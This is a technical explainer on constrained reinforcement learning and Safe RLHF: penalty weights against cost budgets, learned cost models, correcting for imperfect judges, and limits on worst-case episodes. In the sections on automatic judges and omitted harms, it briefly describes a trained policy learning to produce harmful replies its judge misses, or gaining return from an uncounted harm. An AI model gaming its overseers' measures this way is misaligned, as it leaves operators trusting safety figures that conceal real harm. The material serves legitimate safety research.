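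Designers can break the tie by changing the score. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Each penalty weight then has exactly one best policy, and that policy randomises. With a bonus weight of 0.1, a penalty weight of about 1.208 makes the robot go fast with probability 0.4. The penalty weight has to be accurate, because setting it 0.01 too low raises the mean cost to 2.6 minutes, and setting it 0.01 too high lowers the mean cost to 1.4. A bonus weight of 1 shrinks the effect of such an error to about 0.06 minutes, but in a larger problem it would also reward randomness in states where a random action only wastes time.

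Another option is to penalize only the excess over the budget, so that the score is J_r − λ × max(0, J_c − d). *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* proves that if λ is at least λ*, no policy scores above the best feasible return. With λ = 2, the robot's score rises to 6.4 at p = 0.4 and then falls to 4 at p = 1, so the right policy scores highest. But this excess depends on the average over all trips, so the designer cannot compute it as a reward at each step. Penalizing each trip for its own minutes beyond 2 would again favor using one route for every trip. The fast route would score 10 − 3λ and the slow route 4, so the preferred route would switch at λ = 2.

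### Letting the price change during operation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, who proved the zero gap in 2019, explain in a later paper why that theorem is not enough. In their example, an agent patrols a base and two posts. From the base it must move to one of the posts, and from either post it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each post and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

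No fixed pair of rewards for the two posts leads to that solution. Suppose a step at the base earns 1 and a step at each post earns that post's reward. If both posts' rewards are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can, so it spends only half its time at the posts, which need two thirds. If one post's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that post forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same.

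Their remedy is to make the price part of the state. During training, the designer samples many different prices and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train one policy that takes both the situation and the current price as inputs. Once the agent is in use, it applies this policy for a short stretch, measures the average cost over that stretch, c̄, and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c̄ − d))

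The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when the agent's safety cost is over budget and falls when it is under, so it is a running record of how far the agent has exceeded its budget.

In the robot example, the multiplier on the safety cost starts at 0 and is updated after every trip, with η = 0.25. The robot goes fast when the multiplier is below 1.2 and slow when it is above. A fast trip raises the multiplier by 0.75 and a slow trip lowers it by 0.5.

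| Trip | Price before | Route | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Fast | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Slow | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Fast | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.75 | Slow | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 | Slow | 0.75 |

Trips 2 to 6 then repeat indefinitely. Each cycle has two fast trips and three slow ones, the same mix as in the fixed rota that exactly uses up the budget, but nobody had to calculate the proportions. Over any number of trips, the total time in the zone exceeds the allowance of 2 minutes per trip by at most 7 minutes.

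Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under assumptions much like those for the zero gap, every long-run average cost stays within its limit with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest difference between a single cost and its limit. For the robot this bound is 1.125 per trip, although the actual shortfall is zero. A smaller η tightens the bound but makes the penalty adjust more slowly. With η = 0.025, the robot would start with 16 fast trips in a row.

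They also simulated an agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

The guarantee covers the sequence of actions over a long period. An operator cannot freeze the price and keep the current policy, because that policy may be "always fast". An auditor therefore has to test the policy together with the rule that updates its price. The method also requires the agent to measure its cost while it works. Minutes in a pedestrian zone are easy to count, but an injury discovered a month later would change the price too late.

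### When the transition model is uncertain

So far the transition probabilities have been fixed, though possibly unknown. A cautious operator may instead want the cost limit to hold for every model within some range. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that the duality gap can then be greater than zero.

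Their example has a home state, which earns reward, and an away state, which the agent must also visit. One action keeps the agent at home. The other sends it away with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and from the away state it always returns home. The operator judges both the return and the number of visits by their worst cases. The return is lowest when the probability is 0.75, because the agent then spends the least time at home, while the number of visits is lowest at 0.25. The two totals therefore come from different models, and a single occupancy measure no longer determines both.

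With γ = 0.5 and a required discounted total of 0.1 for the visits, their formulas give a best return of 1.727 and a lowest ceiling of 1.755. The gap is only about 1.6 percent of the return, but it affects whether a penalty can select the best policy. In the standard problem, that policy at least ties for the top score at λ*, while here it scores below two extreme policies, one that always stays home and one that always tries to leave.

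The gap depends on which policies the operator allows. If the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose one of the two extreme policies, then follows it throughout, it reaches 1.755 in this example. In a standard CMDP, this has no advantage over randomising at each step. Ma and colleagues mention that other researchers proved a zero gap for a different set of policies. They also point out that training methods that adjust the penalty weight may still succeed when the gap is positive. However, the usual proof that those methods work no longer applies.

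### The case against a fixed penalty

Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot check before training whether a penalty of a given size will meet the safety requirement. If the penalty is too low, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the system may learn nothing useful. A designer who sets a budget of 2 minutes states the requirement directly.

A designer can sometimes know in advance that a penalty weight is high enough, although the objection is right about finding the correct one. At any weight λ above λ*, every policy with the highest penalised return is within budget. This is because the best feasible policy ties for the highest penalised return at λ*, and when the weight rises, only policies with the same or lower cost can match or beat it. For the robot, the slow route showed that λ* is at most 3, so any weight above 3 keeps the policy within budget, but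 the return is 4 instead of 6.4. Training also has to come close to the maximum. If the trained policy's penalised return is ε below the highest, its mean cost can exceed the budget by up to ε/(λ − λ*).

Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty does not keep the system safe while it is still learning. Neither does a budget, and they acknowledge that the CMDP framework alone does not provide a way to explore safely. Their argument about saturation is stronger. Safety requirements usually have a level beyond which reducing the safety cost further brings no useful gain. A fixed penalty still rewards reductions below that level, which is why a robot with a penalty of 3 gives up all its fast trips.

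In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more broadly against fixed penalties in deep learning. They start with problems that no penalty coefficient can solve. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution has sin x exactly at the limit. But if we penalise sin x instead, any coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which leaves the allowance unused.

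A CMDP that allows all randomised policies avoids the worst of this problem, because its best policy within the budget always ties for the highest penalised return at the right penalty weight λ. This guarantee does not extend to a choice from a short list of finished candidates. Suppose the robot has a third route along the edge of the zone, with a return of 5.5 and a cost of 2 minutes, and the operator does not allow mixing. This route is the best of the three within the budget. Its penalised return, 5.5 − 2λ, beats the slow route's only if λ is below 0.75, and the fast route's only if λ is above 1.5. No value of λ selects it, but discarding the routes that exceed the budget and taking the highest return among the rest does.

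Ramirez and colleagues also count the training runs needed to find a suitable penalty coefficient. In one example, at least half of a neural network's connections must be zero. A systematic search needs seven full training runs, two to find coefficients on either side of the target and five to narrow the range. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training can reach the target in one run. A coefficient that works for one task may also fail on the next, because its effect depends on the scales of both the objective and the penalized quantity.

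The last argument from Ramirez and colleagues concerns accountability. Raising a budget from 2 minutes to 3 visibly changes a requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 1.3 to 1.1 looks like routine tuning, but it moves the robot from 0 minutes to 5. They give the example of a language model that should never produce unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers. This danger is real, but it comes from not setting a limit. An operator who publishes the budget and tests the final policy against it can train with a penalty and still be accountable.

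### The case for a single reward

The opposite view starts from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the system receives over time. If so, separate costs are unnecessary in principle, and a designer who needs them has not yet found the right reward. Ray and colleagues also cite the hypothesis, but in support of constraints. They argue that if one number can describe so many goals, cost functions can describe a vast range of limits.

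Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect assigns a probability to each possible history of events. A single reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
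- Transitivity: the ranking never goes round in a circle.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the person mixes both in the same proportion with a third prospect C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

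The reward may then come with a discount factor that varies from step to step.

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that a constrained goal can violate independence, and the operator's preferences in the robot example violate it too. Policy A goes fast 40 percent of the time, and policy B always goes fast. The operator prefers A because B is over budget. If each policy is instead used on 40 percent of trips, with the slow route on the rest, the mixture with A earns 4.96 at a cost of 0.8 minutes, and the mixture with B earns 6.4 at a cost of 2 minutes. Both are within budget, so the operator prefers the mixture with B.

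Continuity fails too. The slow route ranks between A and B, so continuity requires some mixture of A and B to be as good as the slow route. But A alone is better than the slow route, and because A already uses the whole budget, adding even a small share of B exceeds the budget and makes the mixture worse than the slow route.

Giving the system a longer memory does not help. Even a reward that depends on everything that happened during a trip cannot reproduce the operator's ranking of mixed prospects, because the independence condition already applies to complete histories.

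A supporter of the single reward can reply that the operator's ranking is the problem. If a minute among pedestrians does the same harm on every trip, the penalty for it should not depend on what the robot does on other trips. An operator who sets that penalty at 1 should always use the fast route, and one who sets it at 1.5 should never use it. On this view, an average limit of 2 minutes does not express a consistent concern for pedestrians.

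This criticism is serious if the budget is meant to describe what people value, but weaker if the budget is a rule. A city that licenses the robot may set a limit because nobody agrees on how much pedestrian risk faster deliveries justify, and because it does not trust the operator to decide. The operator then has to meet the limit whether or not the limit follows from a consistent set of values.

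Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), distinguish making one policy optimal from ranking all policies correctly. For any deterministic policy that acts on the current state alone, a designer can write a reward that makes it optimal. In that weak sense a reward can express nearly any task, although a randomised policy such as the robot's can be optimal only if it ties with a deterministic one. Ranking all policies correctly is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. No weighted sum does this for a ranking that puts the constraint first and the reward second, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

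They argue that the full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy, so the score must also rank the imperfect ones. Under the budget, the robot's policies improve as p rises from 0 to 0.4 and are infeasible beyond that. A score of the form J_r − λJ_c cannot reproduce this ranking, because it either rises, falls or stays flat over the whole range of p.

### When a penalty is enough

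A penalty works better than a budget when the cost has a real exchange rate with the reward. If the robot's cost were electricity and its reward were delivery fees, the operator could subtract the electricity bill and maximise profit, and a separate budget could only reduce that profit. Ramirez and colleagues likewise exempt from their criticism soft preferences and goals that are one among several.

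A penalty can also replace the budget when, at some penalty weight, the best feasible policy is the only one with the highest penalised return. With a budget of 5 minutes, the robot should always go fast, and any weight between 0 and 1.2 leads to that policy. The designer usually cannot tell in advance whether a problem has this property, but can check afterwards. If a policy has the highest penalised return at some weight and its mean cost equals the budget, no feasible policy has a higher return. If its mean cost is below the budget, its return falls short of the best feasible return by at most the weight times the unused budget. At a weight of 1.3, for instance, the slow route leaves 2 minutes unused, so its return of 4 is at most 2.6 below the best. The true shortfall is 2.4.

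A designer can also use penalties to generate candidate policies, by training with several penalty weights, measuring the return and mean cost of each resulting policy, and discarding those over budget. Where randomising is acceptable, mixing a policy just over budget with one just under it can recover much of the lost return, as it does for the robot. An operator who values every minute saved below the limit can set a budget of 2 minutes and add a small penalty for each minute within it.

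## Deciding what counts as cost and setting the budget

A budget protects people only to the extent that the cost measures harm to them. The delivery robot's operator counts minutes in the pedestrian zone, so a policy that keeps the robot on a crowded pavement just outside the zone has zero cost. Before calculating a mean cost, the operator has to decide which events count, how heavily to weight them, whether different harms share one total, and where an episode begins and ends.

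### Which events count, and how heavily

In simulated robot tasks, usually only a few kinds of events count as costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard test suite. The cost is 1 for every time step a walking robot exceeds a speed limit and 1 for every collision by a wheeled robot.

Most real harms take more rules to define than that. In *SafeCodeRL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models to write software for sensors and connected devices, with security flaws as the cost. The flaws come from a public catalogue of software weaknesses and include database queries that an attacker can hijack and passwords written into the code. An automatic auditor looks for these flaws and gives each a severity score. It then checks whether an attacker's input could reach the dangerous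 line and whether the program cleans the input first. The reported flaw rate counts only the medium and high risks that remain after these checks.

The exclusions affect the cost as much as the list of harms does. Wang and colleagues also drop warnings they cannot reproduce within the limits of the task. This removes false alarms, but a real flaw that appears only on a physical device would add nothing to the cost. An auditor should therefore ask for the exclusion rules as well as the list.

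If every event costs 1, a scratched bicycle counts as much as a broken leg. The designer can assign larger costs to more serious events, but those costs then determine how many minor events offset a serious one. If an injury costs 10 and a scratch costs 1, one more injury and ten fewer scratches leave the total cost unchanged.

### One total or several limits

Suppose an operator compares three candidate policies over 1,000 trips each. The figures are invented.

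| Policy | Scratches | Injuries | Total, each event costing 1 | Total, each injury costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 51 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 36 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

With a budget of 40 events, the operator rejects A and accepts B, which injures six times as many people. B's 20 fewer scratches more than offset its five extra injuries in the count. Weighting injuries by 10 and setting the budget at 60 gives A a lower total than B, but C still passes with five injuries because it causes no scratches. A larger weight would exclude C, but another mixture of harms could then cause the same problem.

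Separate limits of 60 scratches and 2 injuries leave only A. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) sets separate limits of 10 and 25 on two costs in some experiments. Somebody must justify and measure each separate limit, and a rare harm takes many more trips to measure than a common one. A reasonable compromise is to add together the harms that people are willing to trade against each other and give every other harm its own limit.

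### How long an episode lasts

The effect of a per-episode budget depends on what counts as an episode. Suppose two robots each spend 2 minutes per trip in a pedestrian zone, and one makes 12 trips a day while the other makes 24. They use the same amount of a per-trip budget, but pedestrians share the zone with the first robot for 24 minutes a day and with the second for 48. If the purpose is to limit pedestrians' exposure to robots, the budget should cover a whole day, or all the robots in the zone together.

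An accident can also lower an episode's cost by ending it early. If a robot hits somebody after one minute in the zone and the episode ends, its cost is 1, while a robot that crosses without incident has a cost of 5. The designer can prevent this by giving the collision a large cost or its own limit. In the wheeled-robot tasks that Li and colleagues use, a robot that reaches its goal gets a new goal and the episode runs for 1,000 steps, so a budget of 20 allows an average of one collision per 50 steps.

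For a chatbot, an episode is usually a single reply. That makes the mathematics simple, but it leaves out harm that builds up over a conversation. For example, a user might obtain dangerous instructions in ten pieces, none of which would count as harmful by itself.

### Costs learned from people's judgements

People can often recognise a harmful reply or a frightening manoeuvre without being able to write a formula for it. A designer can instead show them pairs of examples, ask which is worse, and train a cost model, a neural network that assigns each example a number, to agree with their answers. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which turns a difference in cost into a probability:

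P(people judge A more harmful than B) = σ(c(A) − c(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For example, if A's cost is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that people will call A more harmful 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the costs to make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

Comparisons alone do not show where harm begins, because the better of two replies may still be dangerous. People also have to answer a second kind of question. In *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask a person which of two actions is better and whether at least one of them would be catastrophic. They train the system directly on these answers and count catastrophes during training, without using a CMDP. In a CMDP, the same kind of warning can set the point on the cost scale that separates safe from unsafe.

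### Safe RLHF, step by step

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. Ordinary RLHF uses one reward for everything people like, while *Safe RLHF* treats helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the episode ends after that reply.

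Paid workers first labeled each reply, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

They then trained two models on these answers, a reward model using only the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model using both the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. For the cost model, they set the probability that a reply with cost c is unsafe to σ(c). This amounts to comparing each reply with an imaginary one with zero cost, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Unsafe replies should therefore get positive costs and safe replies negative ones, whereas the costs discussed so far were all zero or more.

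Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as a limit on every reply, c ≤ 0. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on the mean:

maximise E[r(prompt, reply)] subject to E[c(prompt, reply)] ≤ d

(Their own threshold has the opposite sign.) Training then alternates between updating the language model to increase reward minus λ times cost and adjusting λ based on the measured mean cost.

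Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful replies and added the successful prompts to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, the share of replies that workers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 judged the first-round model against models trained with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none of the fixed weights did as well on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

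However, the negative costs weaken the limit, because very safe replies can offset dangerous ones. If 95 of 100 replies cost −1 each and the other 5 cost 15 each, the mean is −0.2, so the model meets a budget of zero although 5 percent of its replies are harmful. The 2.45 percent is informative because people counted harmful replies directly. An operator who wants to limit the share of harmful replies should state the budget as a share too.

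### What later versions changed

Safe RLHF adjusts λ until the mean cost looks acceptable on the training data, which gives no assurance about new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test that the model can fail. They set aside some prompts before training. During training they require the mean cost plus a safety margin to stay within the limit, and the margin grows with the spread of the costs. Afterwards they run the trained model on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound:

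upper bound = sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation) / √(number of prompts)

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the risk of error that the user accepts. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator might keep the old model. For example, suppose the sample mean is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and δ = 0.1. With 4,000 prompts the bound is about −0.3, which passes a limit of zero, but with 100 prompts it is about +0.8, which fails.

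The high-confidence method returns a model whose true mean cost is over the limit with probability at most δ. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, it never returned a model over the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also compared it with Safe RLHF, training one model with each method at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The high-confidence method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met the first three and exceeded the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per limit is little evidence about failure rates.

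The guarantee holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, which people trying to get around the safeguards will not do. It also covers only the cost model's score, so if that model fails to detect a kind of harm, the language model can pass with high confidence and still cause it.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) changed the cost model because, they argue, comparisons can push a harmless reply into the unsafe range merely for being slightly worse than other harmless replies. A prompt with k replies has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so they conclude that the comparisons outweigh the labels. This argument is weaker than it looks because Dai and colleagues' published training formula includes both replies' labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons.

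Their evidence from human checks is stronger. Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on 2,500 replies labelled simply as safe or unsafe, including harmless replies that contain alarming words. They then ran it and the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF language model. The older cost model passed only 94 replies as safe. Human experts confirmed that 714 of the replies the new model passed were safe, so the older one must have raised at least 620 false alarms. One reply it marked as unsafe contained the words "dangerous and unethical" in a refusal to help steal government data.

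The new cost model also makes mistakes, as experts judged 72 of the 786 replies it passed to be unsafe. Pandit and colleagues count any information that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user intends, so a designer with a different standard would get different error rates.

Other researchers have changed the constraint or when it applies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model instead of limiting the mean. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that balances reward against cost as the language model generates each reply, without changing the model.

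### When the ranking is right and the average is wrong

A cost model can rank every example correctly and still give the wrong mean. Suppose five robot runs have 8, 12, 16, 18 and 96 collisions, and the budget is 20. The mean is 30, so the policy is over budget. Relative to the budget, the true costs are −12, −8, −4, −2 and +76. A learned model might instead assign −12, −8, −4, −2 and +5. It ranks the runs correctly and identifies the one unsafe run, but its mean is −4.2, so the policy appears to be within budget.

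Li and colleagues show that this happens in practice. Robot costs often have a long tail, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more. The Bradley–Terry method tends to produce a more symmetrical distribution and so underestimates the mean. To correct this, they add a "dead zone" above the safety line. In training, the probability that a run is unsafe becomes σ(c − δ) instead of σ(c), where δ is now the width of the dead zone, so the model has to give unsafe runs higher costs to fit the same labels. While the policy trains, the method adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the actual share found in fresh labels.

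On a task where a robot must press the correct button, with a budget of 40, the policy trained on the ordinary cost model had a true mean cost of 50.8, compared with 37.5 for the policy trained with the dead zone. Yet the ordinary cost model was slightly better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, with 82 percent accuracy against 80. A supplier who reports only a cost model's accuracy therefore hasn't shown that its mean is right.

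The dead zone corrects the mean by roughly the right amount, but it does not guarantee a correct mean. On a simpler navigation task with a budget of 20, a width of 1 gave a cost of 18.5, while a width of 0.1 gave 27.5. The labels in these robot tests also came from the simulator's true costs, not from people. When Li and colleagues made 30 percent of the preference labels wrong in the navigation task, the dead zone lost its advantage.

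### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The same caution applies when an operator uses an automatic judge to count harmful replies. Suppose the budget allows 1 percent of replies to be harmful, and the judge flags 0.9 percent. If the judge catches only 60 percent of harmful replies and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 percent, so the policy is over budget. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge flags 90 harmful ones and misses another 60. With this judge, the policy meets the budget only if the flagged share is at most 0.6 percent.

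False alarms push the other way. Let h be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = s × h + f × (1 − h)

and therefore, as long as s is greater than f,

h = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If the judge in the example also flags 0.5 percent of harmless replies, the true rate is 0.004/0.595, or about 0.7 percent, and the policy is within budget. The operator cannot tell from the 0.9 percent alone which case applies. When harm is rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can make up a large share of the flags, because nearly all replies are harmless.

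To find s and f, people have to check a sample of replies, including some the judge did not flag. The sample should come from the candidate under test, since a judge's error rates can differ from one policy to another. If the judge also supplied the training cost, the policy earned reward for helpful but harmful replies that the judge missed, so it may have learned to produce more of them, which would lower the catch rate. If the catch rate fell from 60 to 30 percent, a flagged share of 0.9 percent would mean that 3 percent of replies were harmful.

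A single catch rate can also hide the worst failures. A judge that catches most insults but few instructions for poisoning may still catch 60 percent overall, because insults are more common. If each grave harm has its own budget, the operator also needs a separate catch rate for each.

### Where the budget comes from

The simplest source of a budget is an external rule, such as a condition in a city's licence for delivery robots. The operator still has to translate the rule into a form that training can use. A licence might limit injuries per year across the whole fleet, while training needs a cost per trip, so the operator must estimate the number of trips and the risk per minute spent among pedestrians.

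Without such a rule, the operator can base the budget on how much harm people cause when they do the same job. If couriers on bicycles spend 2 minutes per delivery in the zone, the operator can limit the robot to 2 minutes as well. The comparison is fair only if the robot and the couriers deliver to the same places and the operator counts harm the same way for both. A robot's cameras record every near miss, while a courier may report only crashes. A minute with a heavy robot may also be more dangerous than a minute with a bicycle.

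The cost of the system already in use is another possible baseline. In their comparison with Safe RLHF, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues found that their starting model had a mean cost of about zero, and set the limit at −10 to require an improvement of 10. A limit set this way is easy to meet if the old system was bad, so "no worse than today" is a weak guarantee unless today's cost is acceptable.

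Whatever the source of the budget, the operator should fix it before seeing the candidates' results, since every policy is feasible under some budget. Suppose the robot's budget is 2 minutes, and a candidate earns 7 per trip at a cost of 2.5 minutes, while the best policy within the budget earns 6.4. Someone who wants the higher return can easily find reasons why the limit should have been 2.5 minutes. Changing the list of harms, the length of an episode or the correction for the judge could also bring the candidate within the budget, so the operator should write these down in advance. If the budget later proves to be a mistake, the operator can still change it openly, give the reason, and test the candidates again on new episodes.

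### A budget of 20 for every task

A budget set without knowledge of the task may be unworkable. Li and colleagues normally give harder tasks larger budgets. To test that practice, they also trained policies with the same budget of 20 on all six of their Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table shows three of these tasks, two with wheeled robots and one, HalfCheetah, with a running robot.

| Task and its usual budget | Cost used in training | Return with the usual budget | Return with a budget of 20 |
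|---|---|---|---|
| Press the correct button (40) | True cost | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| Press the correct button (40) | Learned, with dead zone | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| Push a box to a target (35) | True cost | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Push a box to a target (35) | Learned, with dead zone | 3.20 | 1.77 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | True cost | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | Learned, with dead zone | 2,367 | 2,565 |

On the button and box tasks, returns collapsed for every method, including the one trained on the true cost. For the running robot, a budget of 20 was four times the usual one and raised returns by only 7 or 8 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform budget is uninformative because it is too loose for easy tasks and too tight for hard ones.

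That is a good reason to vary budgets in a benchmark, which is meant to reveal differences between training methods, but a poor reason to relax a safety limit. If a real robot could press its buttons only by hitting 40 things per episode, the operator should conclude that the robot is not ready for the job. The operator can still run a small pilot, with policies that are not candidates, to estimate the return each budget allows. If no useful policy fits the budget, the remaining options are better equipment, an easier task or not deploying.

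### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Every choice above is open to the objection that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around" from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues addressed this objection in 2019, replying that people can teach costs by example and that separate costs may be easier to learn.

Safe RLHF gives this reply some support. When workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with each other 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference. A model that Dai and colleagues trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than that of models trained with Safe RLHF.

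Researchers have also reused costs across tasks, as Ray and colleagues expected. The experiments in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use a cost model that Dai and colleagues released for Safe RLHF. Reusing the model avoids collecting the labels again, but it also carries over any blind spots in them. On held-out examples, the model distinguished safe replies from unsafe ones 86 percent of the time.

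So the objection is correct that the problem moves into the list of harms, the instructions to the workers and the errors of the cost model. These are easier to inspect than a single reward that mixes safety with everything else, because an outsider can read the list and measure the errors. An omitted harm is harder to find because it adds nothing to the recorded cost. The best available check is to have people review episodes with zero cost, especially those from the candidate with the highest return, since that return may come partly from a harm that nobody counted. In the robot's case, they would see it driving along the crowded pavement.

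## Limits on the average and limits on the worst episodes

A policy can meet a budget on the mean cost even if some episodes far exceed that budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate this with an invented policy that costs 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. An operator who finds this unacceptable can limit a different quantity. The table applies the main options to this policy, with a limit of 25. C is the total cost of an episode and cₜ is the cost at step t.

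| Limit | Condition | The example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[C] ≤ 25 | Passes, with a mean of 10 |
| Chance | P(C > 25) ≤ δ | Passes if δ is 0.1, fails if δ is 0.05 |
| CVaR at 10% | Average cost of the worst tenth ≤ 25 | Fails, with a CVaR of 100 |
| Anytime | P(c₀ + … + cₜ ≤ 25 at every step t) = 1 | Fails in 10 episodes |
| Every step | cₜ ≤ w at every step t | Depends on how the 100 builds up |
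| Every starting state | J_c(π, s) ≤ 25 for every s | Depends on where the costly episodes start |

### What a limit on the mean guarantees

A budget on mean cost restricts the worst episodes only loosely. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most the entire cost, so their mean cost (CVaR at 10%) is at most ten times the overall mean. A mean budget of 25 therefore allows a CVaR of up to 250. Rarer failures can be larger still. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) considers a policy with zero cost in 95 percent of episodes. Under the same budget, the remaining episodes could cost 500 each.

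Training against a mean budget does not fix this, because the usual methods adjust the multiplier λ using only the mean. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, two policies with the same mean get the same correction, even if one costs 10 in every episode and the other costs 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the other nine. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "expectation myopia".

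The main advantage of limiting the mean cost is that a linear program can find the best policy. McMahan notes that this problem is NP-hard under chance and anytime limits, even if policies may randomise.

### Limiting the share of bad episodes

A chance limit requires the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold to be at most δ. With a threshold of 25 and δ = 0.1, the example policy passes, because exactly a tenth of its episodes cost more than 25. It would still pass if those episodes cost 10,000 each, because the limit doesn't depend on how far an episode's cost exceeds the threshold.

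Researchers also call this a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. VaR at 10% is the smallest number that at most 10% of episodes exceed. In the example, VaR is 0 at 10% and 100 at 5%, so an operator who chose 10% because it is a round number would miss the risk.

Computing the best policy is harder than for the mean because the right action depends on the cost so far. Suppose two robots are in the same place, but one has used 24 of its 25 units and the other has used none. The first should be more careful, yet a policy that looks only at the place cannot tell them apart. The remedy is to add the remaining budget, b, to the state. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, then calculate the probability q of an overrun step by step. Without discounting, and for a policy that takes action a, their formula becomes

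q(s, b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − c(s, a))

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The probability is 1 once b falls below zero, and 0 if the episode ends before that. To keep the table of budgets finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up. Any policy that passes the rounded test also meets the real limit, but a policy whose cost often ends just under the threshold may fail the test.

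Even so, the best policy can be hard to find. In 2024 McMahan described the best policy under a chance limit as provably impossible to approximate efficiently, but his 2025 paper gave the first polynomial-time approximation. The results are compatible because the 2025 method may exceed the limit by a small chosen margin, and finding a policy that meets the limit exactly can still be hard.

A problem that is hard to compute does not necessarily need much more data to learn. Lu and Yi prove that the data needed to get close to the best return grows with the required accuracy just as it does in an ordinary MDP. Certifying safety requires additional data, which grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples the additional amount. Their proof assumes that a planner has already solved the hard computation.

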